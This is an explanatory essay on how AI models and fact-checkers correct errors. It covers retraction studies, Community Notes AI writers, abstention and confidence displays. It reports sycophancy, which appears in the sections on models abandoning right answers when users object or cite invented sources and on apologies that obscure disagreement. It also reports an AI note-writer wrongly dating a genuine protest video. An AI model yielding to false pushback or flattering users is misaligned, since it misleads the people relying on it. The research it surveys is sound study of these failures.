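Suppose an assistant wrongly tells Ana that the buses are free, and later says it was mistaken. The second message is a *retraction*, a source's statement that something it said was wrong. It should correct her belief, but it also reveals an error she might never have noticed, so it could reduce her trust in the assistant. News organisations have faced this problem for much longer than AI companies.

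### When a news outlet retracts a story

*The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) measured both effects in an experiment with 2,862 Americans. All participants first saw a simulated Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Toronto man had become an executioner for ISIS. The CBC and the *New York Times* had both retracted real stories based on this man's claims. Participants then saw a second feed containing the CBC's retraction, a third party's post questioning the story, both, or neither. The table shows how each group differed from the people who saw neither, in points on four-point scales.

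| Second feed | Gain in accuracy of belief | Loss of trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| **Retraction** | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| **Third party's challenge** | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| **Retraction, then challenge** | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| **Challenge, then retraction** | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Among people who saw neither post, 63.3% thought the claim was accurate, compared with 53.2% after the challenge and 19.0% after the retraction. Relative to how much people's answers varied, the retraction's effect on belief was more than seven times its effect on trust.

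Whether the CBC's retraction came before or after a third party's challenge made no measurable difference to trust. When a third party had already challenged the story, a retraction lowered trust in the CBC by a further 0.08 points and improved the accuracy of belief by another 0.41. People say in surveys that they value outlets that admit mistakes, but a Swedish experiment cited by Freitag and colleagues found no greater trust in news that included a correction.

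The challenge consisted only of a question about why news organisations had relied on such a source, with no claim that the story was false. The experiment therefore can't show whether an outlet loses more trust when it admits an error or when someone else proves it. It also used a single story from an outlet that few Americans know well, and measured trust within minutes. Trust fell most among people who initially trusted the media most. This may matter for assistants because many users start out trusting them.

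### When a chatbot corrects itself

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, by Biswadeep Sen and Yi-Chieh Lee, describes a similar experiment with AI. The researchers recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false statement about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants learned of the error from a web page, Drew itself, or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry. The table shows how far belief in the false statement fell and how participants then rated Drew, all on seven-point scales.

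| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Web page** | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| **Drew** | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| **Expert chatbot** | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |

Although the three corrections changed beliefs about equally, participants rated Drew higher when it had corrected itself. Several took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. One person in the group that heard from Dr. Kerry instead suspected that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" a lie.

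Each group began with only 40 people, and the published statistics imply that the analysis covered only 102 of the 120. The advantage in trustworthiness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4 points. People in the self-correction group had just received accurate information from Drew, while the others got it from someone else, so some of the difference may not be due to the admission.

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction didn't damage Drew's credibility. Their experiment can't establish that, because every group saw the error and nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness beforehand. Drew may have lost some trust in all three groups, but less when it corrected itself. Sen and Lee also cite research by Bluvstein and colleagues that included an error-free comparison. People in that research found agents that corrected their own errors more humanlike and capable than agents that made none,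 though seeming capable is only one part of being trusted.

### Admission, exposure and silence

The two experiments had different comparison groups, which may explain why they appear to disagree about whether admitting an error reduces trust. Participants who saw neither post about the CBC's story had no way of learning from the experiment that it was wrong, whereas everyone who talked to Drew learned of its error. Both results make sense if people trust a source most when they never discover its error, less when the source admits it, and least when somebody else exposes it. People can lose trust without any admission, as they did when Jones and colleagues showed them the correct answers.

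Relative to the number of people each persuaded, the third party's challenge damaged trust in the CBC more than the retraction did. The challenge lowered the share who believed the story by 10 percentage points, while the retraction lowered it by 44. The total loss of trust was slightly smaller after the challenge, but that difference could be due to chance.

If this ordering is right, a company that cares only about trust should admit an error when exposure is likely enough. For example, if exposure loses twice as much trust as admission, the company should admit the error only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. The chance may well be that high for a viral mistake by Grok, but it almost never is for a false alarm in a private chat. A company therefore has little reputational reason to retract the errors that users are least likely to discover themselves.

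Users have good reason to value a source that retracts its errors. If an assistant gives 100 verdicts, 90 of them right, and later withdraws five of the ten wrong ones, 90 of the remaining 95 are right, or about 95%. Users should therefore have more confidence in its remaining verdicts than in those of an assistant that was equally accurate at first but never retracts anything. This holds only if the assistant withdraws a larger share of its wrong verdicts than of its right ones. If it withdrew half of each, 45 right and five wrong verdicts would remain, and its accuracy would still be 90%.

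### What people want from an apology

Chatbots often apologise when they admit an error. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies for three chatbot mistakes: suggesting nursing or teaching to a young woman who liked problem-solving and teamwork, inventing an academic citation, and giving the wrong time for a booking. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry", an explanatory one gave the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one described the harm it might have done. The same correction followed each apology.

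Participants generally preferred the explanatory apology and liked the rote one least. When the chatbot had given sexist career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, partly because an explanation that blamed the training data could sound like an excuse. They had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a citation. Many of those who chose a rote apology liked that it was short and direct.

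The researchers also asked whether people would trust the chatbot to be right next time. Participants trusted it more after the booking mistake than after the sexist advice, which gives some support to the prediction that errors that look like bias damage trust more than errors that look like ignorance. But the invented citation hurt trust about as much as the sexist advice did, so bias isn't the only thing that makes an error seem serious.

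Participants judged somebody else's conversation, and the main results concern which apology they preferred. An apology that people like may not restore their trust or change what they believe. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which none of the strategies tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored trust after repeated failures. Showing people that the system had improved raised trust above its original level.

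### Why a retraction can leave part of the belief in place

A retraction may change beliefs less than it should, even when nobody doubts it. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis showed this in experiments with a total of 1,212 participants, using a guessing game that removed politics, memory and suspicion of motives.

A computer chose a "truth ball", yellow or blue, and put it in a box with two yellow and two blue "noise balls". Participants saw the colours of balls drawn from the box with replacement and estimated the probability that the truth ball was yellow. Three of the five balls are yellow if the truth ball is yellow, and two if it is blue, so one yellow draw should raise the probability from 50% to 60%.

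Sometimes the computer then retracted an earlier draw by revealing that it had been a noise ball. If the yellow draw was noise, it contained no information about the truth ball, so the probability should return to 50%. A new blue draw would also return it to 50%, so the retraction and the new draw are equally informative. Yet participants' estimates moved only about half as much after a retraction as after an equivalent new draw.

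Gonçalves and colleagues think that retractions are harder to process than direct evidence. A blue draw is direct evidence about the truth ball, but a retraction is only information about earlier evidence, and people have to work out what they would have believed without that evidence. Participants took longer to respond to retractions, and their estimates varied more and were further from the correct answer. Retractions of the most recent draw were easier to process because people could go back to their previous estimate, and the shortfall was 35–40% instead of 50–55%.

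If people treat an assistant's retractions the same way, Ana will keep more of her false belief when the assistant only says "please disregard what I told you about the buses" than when it also quotes the fare table. An immediate retraction should work better than one made after she has read several other things about fares. The CBC's retraction may have been so effective because its post was the only evidence participants had for the story, so they could easily work out what to believe without it.

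### Monday's answer doesn't reach Sunday's reader

Fact-checking organisations that sign the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles commit to publishing and following a corrections policy, and to trying to make sure that readers see the corrected version. But a corrected article doesn't reach people who read the original and never return. Sen and Lee cite evidence that retractions on web pages often miss those who saw the error.

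An assistant has no single article to amend. Full Fact's daily tests showed that an assistant can give a wrong answer one day and a right one the next. The right answer reaches only the people who ask on the second day, and the wrong one stays in the first day's chats. Nor does the right answer count as a retraction under the definition in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), which requires the model to state explicitly that its earlier answer falls short of what the user asked for.

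Assistants usually don't follow up with the people they have misinformed. Products such as ChatGPT display a general notice that they can make mistakes, but the notice doesn't tell Ana which of her answers was wrong. Companies sometimes publicly explain conspicuous failures, as xAI did after Grok's posts about "white genocide". Individual systems occasionally admit errors too, as the automated note-writer on X did over the protest video. These admissions don't help people whose wrong answers never became news.

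To retract an ordinary error, a company would first have to discover it, then find every conversation containing the same mistake, often in different words. Some users would object to the company searching their old chats. Sending the correction would be the easy part, since Meta used to notify people who had shared a post that fact-checkers rated false. A correction shown only when users return would miss those who try an assistant once.

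Ashktorab and colleagues designed their apology using the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve typical features of a full apology. One feature is that the apology reaches the person harmed. A company's public statement about bus fares does little for Ana if she never sees it and boards without a ticket.

### Giving way under pressure

An assistant often admits an error only after the user objects. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) gives examples from students' chats in which ChatGPT apologised and told the student "You are correct". Such a reply doesn't show whether the student was correct. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call *sycophancy*, so they may abandon a right answer as readily as a wrong one.

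*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that just asking models "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of their answers. When users asserted something false, the models reversed 13–27.5% of their correct judgements. These figures measure how often models abandon right answers, but a fair assessment must also count how often they correct wrong ones.

Lee (2026) counted both in *Room to Reconsider*. He gave small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The table shows results for two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Before answering again, they could write either a short reply of up to 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) or a long one of up to 1,024.

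| Model and reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B, short** | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| **Qwen3-4B, long** | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| **Qwen3-8B, short** | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| **Qwen3-8B, long** | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |

With room to reason, the models repaired many more errors, while the share of right answers they abandoned rose for one model and hardly changed for the other. Whether the challenge helps overall also depends on how accurate the model was at first. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it repairs and k the share of right answers it abandons, its accuracy changes by

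(1 − a) × c − a × k

Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time before the challenge, so it had many errors to repair. If an assistant that was right 90% of the time responded to challenges in the same way, its accuracy would fall to 82%. For every 100 answers, it would repair about four wrong ones and abandon about 12 right ones. A user who saw it switch between a right and a wrong answer should therefore assume the original was more likely to be right. To avoid losing accuracy, the assistant would have to abandon fewer than 5% of its right answers.

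A bare challenge may not help when the model doesn't know the answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) took 81 factual questions that a small model had answered wrongly twice. Asking again corrected two of the errors, while telling the model the right answer corrected 75–95%. Reasoning can help a model choose among four options, as in Lee's test, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Tran also found that stating a plausible wrong answer caused many models that had been right to answer wrongly.

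A model may adopt whatever answer it is given, even a wrong one. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that repeating an answer without naming a source produced harmful changes 66.5% of the time when the answer was wrong and beneficial changes 63.1% of the time when it was right. A model that responds this way isn't distinguishing good objections from bad ones.

Newer models resist false claims well when they can easily check them. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models with reasoning modes off. A simulated user pushed a wrong answer three times. By the end, the models had accepted it in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts, but in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where refuting it took many clues. Most of these concessions came from models that couldn't solve the puzzle. When the researchers set two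 of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, to reason as much as possible, neither accepted a wrong answer on any hard puzzle.

Long-debunked myths are probably like the well-established facts in this respect. Breaking news may be more like the hard puzzles, except that extra reasoning can't replace evidence that nobody has published yet. In public threads, the person who posted the false claim is often the one most motivated to object to an accurate correction.

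For an assistant to be correctable, it must give way more readily when the user is right. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured this directly by having simulated users push seven models towards both right and wrong answers. Their measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of correct objections that the model accepts, F is the share of incorrect objections that it accepts, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that accepts 80% of correct objections and 20% of incorrect ones scores 1.7. A model that accepts 95% of correct objections and 80% of incorrect ones scores only 0.8, even though it repairs more errors.

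Only the two GPT-6 models in the study were good at telling correct objections from incorrect ones. When an objection cited a source that the model couldn't look up, five of the seven models became more likely to give way, and four became worse at telling the two kinds of objection apart. More forceful wording made little difference. Someone trying to overturn an accurate fact-check may therefore have more success by inventing a reference than by insisting.

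Users can also mistake politeness for a retraction. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged 14 models and found an explicit apology in 33% of the 32,340 replies. In 59% of those, the model kept its original claim. Models dropped their claims in anywhere from 0.8% of replies (GPT-5.2) to 40% (a small, older DeepSeek model). *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models obscure their disagreement with false claims by using agreeable phrases, and that the wording of the disagreement affects how well they correct people's beliefs.

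If Ana thinks the buses are free and objects to an assistant's accurate answer about fares, an apology at the start of its reply may lead her to stop reading and conclude that she was right. The result could be worse if the assistant actually agrees with her. People in Sen and Lee's experiment rated a chatbot as more trustworthy when it corrected itself, and someone who can't tell a real correction from a false one may also trust an assistant more when it retracts an accurate answer.

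## Ways to prevent errors and limit their cost

Retractions seldom reach the people an assistant has misled, so it is better to stop an error before anyone reads it. Giving a model better evidence, or having it decline to answer when it is unsure, can lower the error rate. Other measures make errors easier to spot or change how much readers rely on the answers. Most of these measures have drawbacks, usually delay, fewer answers or less trust in accurate verdicts.

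### Giving the model better evidence

An assistant can look a claim up in a library of professional fact-checks instead of relying on memory or a web search. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this helps. The researchers asked 15 models to predict which of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", it had given each of about 6,000 claims checked since 2007. The models were DeepSeek's V3 and R1; three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2; Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash-Lite, Flash Thinking and Pro; and OpenAI's o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the last two both with and without web search.

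The researchers scored the models with a measure called macro F1. For each rating, such as "Half true", precision is the share of the model's "Half true" verdicts that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's "Half true" claims that the model found. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1, and picking ratings at random would score about 0.16 on these claims. The table shows scores for five of the models.

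| | Own knowledge | With web search | With six PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| **Llama 3.2 (largest)** | 0.20 | not tested | 0.84 |

Standard models relying on their own knowledge scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored only 0.06 higher on average. Search helped OpenAI's models a lot, but Gemini models rarely cited a page and scored slightly lower with search than without it.

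The gain from the summaries is less impressive than it looks, because each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six in 98% of cases, so a model mostly had to recognise it and copy the rating. The experiment shows that models can apply an existing fact-check, which is useful when thousands of people ask about the same rumour, but not that they can check a claim nobody has checked. The models also seldom abstained when the right summary was missing, although their instructions offered "Not enough information" as an answer.

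The low scores overstate how often the models would mislead users. A model that calls a claim "False" when PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" loses points, but its user still learns that the claim is untrue. All 15 models date from March 2025 or earlier. In a study by He and colleagues, a newer chatbot was right at least 80% of the time, though it only had to choose between true, false and unverifiable. But Wack and colleagues found that models did worse on false stories that no fact-checker had covered.

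Every assistant that uses a library of fact-checks also inherits the fact-checkers' mistakes and judgement calls. Fact-checkers often rate the same statement differently, so an assistant that copies one outlet will sometimes contradict another. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center found that nearly 99% of the sources cited by OpenAI's search models were generally credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but that the sources leaned left overall. Some conservatives may take that as a reason to dismiss accurate verdicts.

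### Letting people who disagree vote first

Community Notes takes a different approach, where an AI can propose a correction but human raters decide whether the public sees it. X's algorithm tries to separate how helpful a note is from how well it suits one political side. In simplified form, it assumes that

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

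The algorithm estimates all these quantities from the ratings and displays a note only if its estimated helpfulness is high enough. Suppose 90 left-leaning raters find a note helpful and ten right-leaning raters don't. The note would get 90% approval in a simple vote, but the algorithm would attribute the split to political slant and predict that a rater in the middle would be about as likely to reject the note as to approve it.

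Requiring approval from both sides can filter out errors because one side may notice a mistake that the other overlooks. Suppose each side approves 60% of accurate notes and 20% of mistaken ones, and the two judge independently. Requiring both to approve lets through 36% of the accurate notes and 4% of the mistaken ones. An accurate note is then nine times as likely to pass as a mistaken one, up from three times with one side's approval, but 64% of accurate notes are rejected. The filter is weaker when both sides make the same mistake, as they might with a convincing fake photograph.

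In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of MIT tested an AI writer under these rules from November 2025 to January 2026. One model, Grok 4 Fast, gathered evidence, and another, GPT-5 mini, decided whether a note was worthwhile and, if so, wrote it. Li and Bakker compared the AI's notes with human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

| | AI writer | Human writers |
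|---|---|---|
| **Notes** | 1,614 | 1,332 |
| **Rated helpful and displayed** | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| **Rated not helpful** | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| **Median number of ratings** | 22 | 51 |
| **Average helpfulness score, counting only people who rated every note on a post** | 0.21 | 0.18 |

X displayed a smaller share of the AI's notes than of human-written ones, but people could write a note immediately, while the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged the post. Late notes collect fewer ratings, and the algorithm holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored significantly higher than the human-written ones. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all preferred the AI's notes on average, although the advantage shrank towards the political extremes.

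However, a helpful rating doesn't prove that a note is accurate. Raters were more likely to praise AI notes than human ones for their sources and neutral language, but those who had complaints ticked "incorrect" about as often for AI notes (24.0%) as for human ones (22.6%). They also said more often that the AI notes weren't needed, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where assistants make many of their mistakes.

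Other AI writers have done well too. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the US think tank R Street, covers 24 automated accounts over the seven months to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of their notes and 8.9% of human notes. Part of that gap exists because about 18% of the human notes said that a post was not misleading, and X never displays those. Without them, the human figure would be about 10.8%. Most notes by both AI and human writers never got enough ratings for a decision, and those that did waited a median of about six hours.

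Since then, AI has come to write most of the notes that people see. Indicator found that eight automated accounts wrote 50.3% of all displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own AI writer alone wrote 52% of displayed notes in June, and that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in about a year. Before X's writer submits a note, other models try to predict whether raters will find it helpful and check pictures against the cited sources. Once three people have rated the note, another model can delete it if it looks likely to fail. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a format X is also trying, in which an AI drafts a note and human contributors rate the draft.

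With so few writers, one flaw in a popular system could affect thousands of notes. X also trains its AI writer on past ratings, so it learns to write notes that raters approve of. Those notes will usually be accurate, but a false note that both sides find convincing would count as a success.

### Whose sources the assistant cites

An assistant can also make an accurate correction more persuasive by its choice of sources. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, showed 682 Americans a partisan false story followed by an AI's verdict. The story favoured the participant's side or the other side, and the AI cited a source from either side or a third party. Citing a source from the participant's own side improved the correction when the story also favoured that side, but otherwise the source's politics had no consistent effect. Participants' views of the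 verdict and the AI depended more consistently on which side the story favoured.

Young and de-Wit's model predicts this, since the source is speaking against its own side. An assistant could use the result without knowing anything about its user, by identifying which side a claim favours and looking for a reliable source on that side that rejects it. The search models that DeVerna and colleagues tested would often have answered pro-conservative falsehoods with sources from the opposing side, because their sources leaned heavily left.

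Choosing sources this way doesn't make the verdict more accurate, and it could make a false alarm more convincing. It may also tempt companies to build assistants that cite only what their users like to read. Such assistants could be less accurate, as seems to have happened with He and colleagues' right-leaning chatbot.

Showing people the evidence for a correction is safer than appealing to authority. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) compared the two approaches and found that an AI lost credibility when it relied on authority. Evidence also gives readers something to check in case the verdict is wrong.

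### Answering less often

An assistant can avoid some errors by not answering, but it will also withhold some correct answers. Suppose it gets 100 questions and is right on 95% of the 60 easy ones and 60% of the 40 hard ones. If it answers everything, it gives 81 right answers and 19 wrong ones. If it skips the hard questions, it gives 57 right answers and 3 wrong ones, which avoids 16 errors but loses 24 correct answers.

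Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much an error costs. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and silence is worth nothing, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above

c / (1 + c)

If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%, and the assistant should attempt the hard questions. If an error does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%, and the assistant should skip them. On tests that don't penalise wrong answers, the threshold is zero, so guessing always gives a better expected score than skipping.

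Models also have to detect which questions are hard for them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which a large Llama model hallucinated less than any other when it answered, but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered. They also studied how people react to refusals by having 599 Americans each read an AI's replies to 18 questions on topics such as health and law. The AI refused none, two or four of the questions, and half of the answers it gave were false.

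People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. When the AI refused twice, giving a reason, such as that it had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it refused four times, explanations made no significant difference. Training models on user satisfaction may therefore teach them to guess.

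Participants also didn't think an AI's other answers were more accurate if it sometimes refused to answer. Nahar and colleagues had wondered whether refusals would make it seem more careful. Participants were right not to trust it more, since half the answers it gave were false however often it refused. If a real assistant refused mainly the questions it would get wrong, its remaining answers would deserve more trust. The experiment can't show whether people would learn to trust such an assistant's answers more.

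A fact-checking assistant also has to be careful how it says that it can't reach a verdict, because an undecided verdict can make people more likely to believe a false headline. "I found no announcement on the bus company's website" is more useful to Ana than "I can't confirm this". In the Community Notes field test, the AI wrote nothing on 6.9% of posts because it lacked evidence. Writing nothing is easier for a note-writer than for a chatbot, since nobody is waiting for the note-writer to reply.

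### Showing how sure the model is

An unsure assistant could state its level of confidence instead of staying silent or guessing. If Ana is 70% sure that the buses are free, and an assistant says this is false and that it is 95% sure, her belief should fall to 11%. If the assistant is only 60% sure, her belief should fall only to 61%. This works only if the assistant is right about 95% of the time when it claims to be 95% sure, but models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

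People may misunderstand a chatbot's confidence percentage even if it is accurate. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked. Another, asked to imagine a confident answer that proved wrong, said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

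The researchers then tested several formats on 5,151 people, including labels, percentages, cautious wording and information about sources. Confidence and source indicators slightly affected people's first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People may therefore react less strongly to a confident mistake than they imagine, although seeing an error in a one-off experiment isn't the same as discovering one in an answer they had acted on.

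Showing an AI's uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily make people more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, uncertain words shaded red, or none of these. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the formats reliably made people's answers more accurate.

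Expressing uncertainty in plain words has had somewhat better results. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on a model's wrong answers when the answers began "I'm not sure, but..." An impersonal phrase about uncertainty worked less well. Warren and colleagues cite another study, in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. A confidence cue helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it reduces their reliance on wrong answers more than their reliance on right ones.

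### Telling everyone to be careful

The notice "AI can make mistakes" takes little effort to add and is easy to ignore. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better for people who use AI for health information. In their preregistered experiment with 500 participants, 116 saw only the usual notice. The other 384 first read cards that described particular risks, each with an example of a bad answer. Some sets of cards focused on health, and some explained how language models produce text.

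| Average, out of 5 | Usual notice | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust in AI for health information** | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| **Confidence in deciding when to use it** | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation, and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. People's confidence about when to rely on AI also fell slightly, but that could be due to chance. Explaining how the models work had no significant effect on trust or confidence. Many participants wrote that they would be cautious and check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

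An overall loss of trust, like any general warning, makes people believe right answers less as well as wrong ones. Suppose Ana correctly thinks an assistant is 90% accurate, and a warning persuades her that the figure is 80%. If she is 70% confident in a claim and the assistant says it is false, her confidence will now fall to 37% instead of 21%. This leaves her 16 points closer to the truth if the assistant is wrong and 16 points further from it if the assistant is right. Among claims she finds this believable, about four in five of the assistant's "false" verdicts are right, so the warning would usually do harm.

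The trade-off is different for people who trust AI too much. Among participants who saw only the usual notice, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were the most confident about when to use them. The cards reduced trust most among the least knowledgeable participants, bringing it closer to that of better-informed people. Participants who already knew more became more confident about when to rely on AI. Zhou and colleagues measured how confident people felt but not whether they made better decisions about using AI.

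A narrower warning might reduce trust in accurate answers less. Since many known errors involve pictures or videos, an assistant could warn users specifically about new images and suggest looking for the original. This would mostly preserve trust in its answers about old myths.

### One protest video

In October 2025 the American broadcaster MSNBC posted a video on X of large crowds at a "No Kings" protest in Boston. An AI note-writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note dating the footage to 2017, but NewsGuard and the BBC established that it was new. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted. People accused MSNBC of manipulation, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

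A library of fact-checks would probably not have prevented the error, because the video had only just started spreading and nobody had checked it yet. The library might even have supplied an article about other protest footage that really was old, and models often answer anyway when given the wrong article. Once NewsGuard and the BBC had reported on the video, the library could have stopped other assistants from repeating the error.

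X's entry tests for AI writers wouldn't have caught the error either. They check that a note's links work, that it isn't abusive and that it addresses the claim without giving opinions, but they don't check whether it is true. X's own AI writer has a more promising check: if a note claims that footage is old, the cited page must show exactly the same footage. That would have blocked the mistaken note unless its source had also misdated the video. But Miller and colleagues describe the check as part of X's writer, and other developers don't have to use it.

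The vote kept the note off MSNBC's post, but it couldn't keep the note secret, because contributors have to see a draft to rate it and any of them can take a screenshot. In a private chat, there would have been no vote. A user who asked about the video and got the same wrong date could have shared that answer just as easily.

The AI could have prevented the whole episode by not writing a note, if it had recognised that it couldn't date the footage. Little would have been lost, since a missing note does no harm to a genuine video. A chatbot that abstained would have left its user without an answer, and calling the footage "unverifiable" might have made some people doubt it. A confidence score would have helped only if the AI was unsure, and anyone sharing a screenshot could have cropped out the score.

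Better-chosen sources could have made matters worse by making the wrong date more believable to MSNBC's own viewers. A general warning might have made a few people hesitate, but it wouldn't have told them that this particular note was wrong. People who already distrusted MSNBC had little reason to apply the warning to a note they liked. The bot eventually posted a correction with a screenshot of its mistake, but the accusation had already spread.

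The video was genuine, but X doesn't display notes that confirm a post, so MSNBC's audience couldn't have learned this from Community Notes. The programme could have helped more if the video had been a fake that an assistant called real. A note could then have appeared under the post, and research that Miller and colleagues cite found that reposts fall by 46% after X attaches one.
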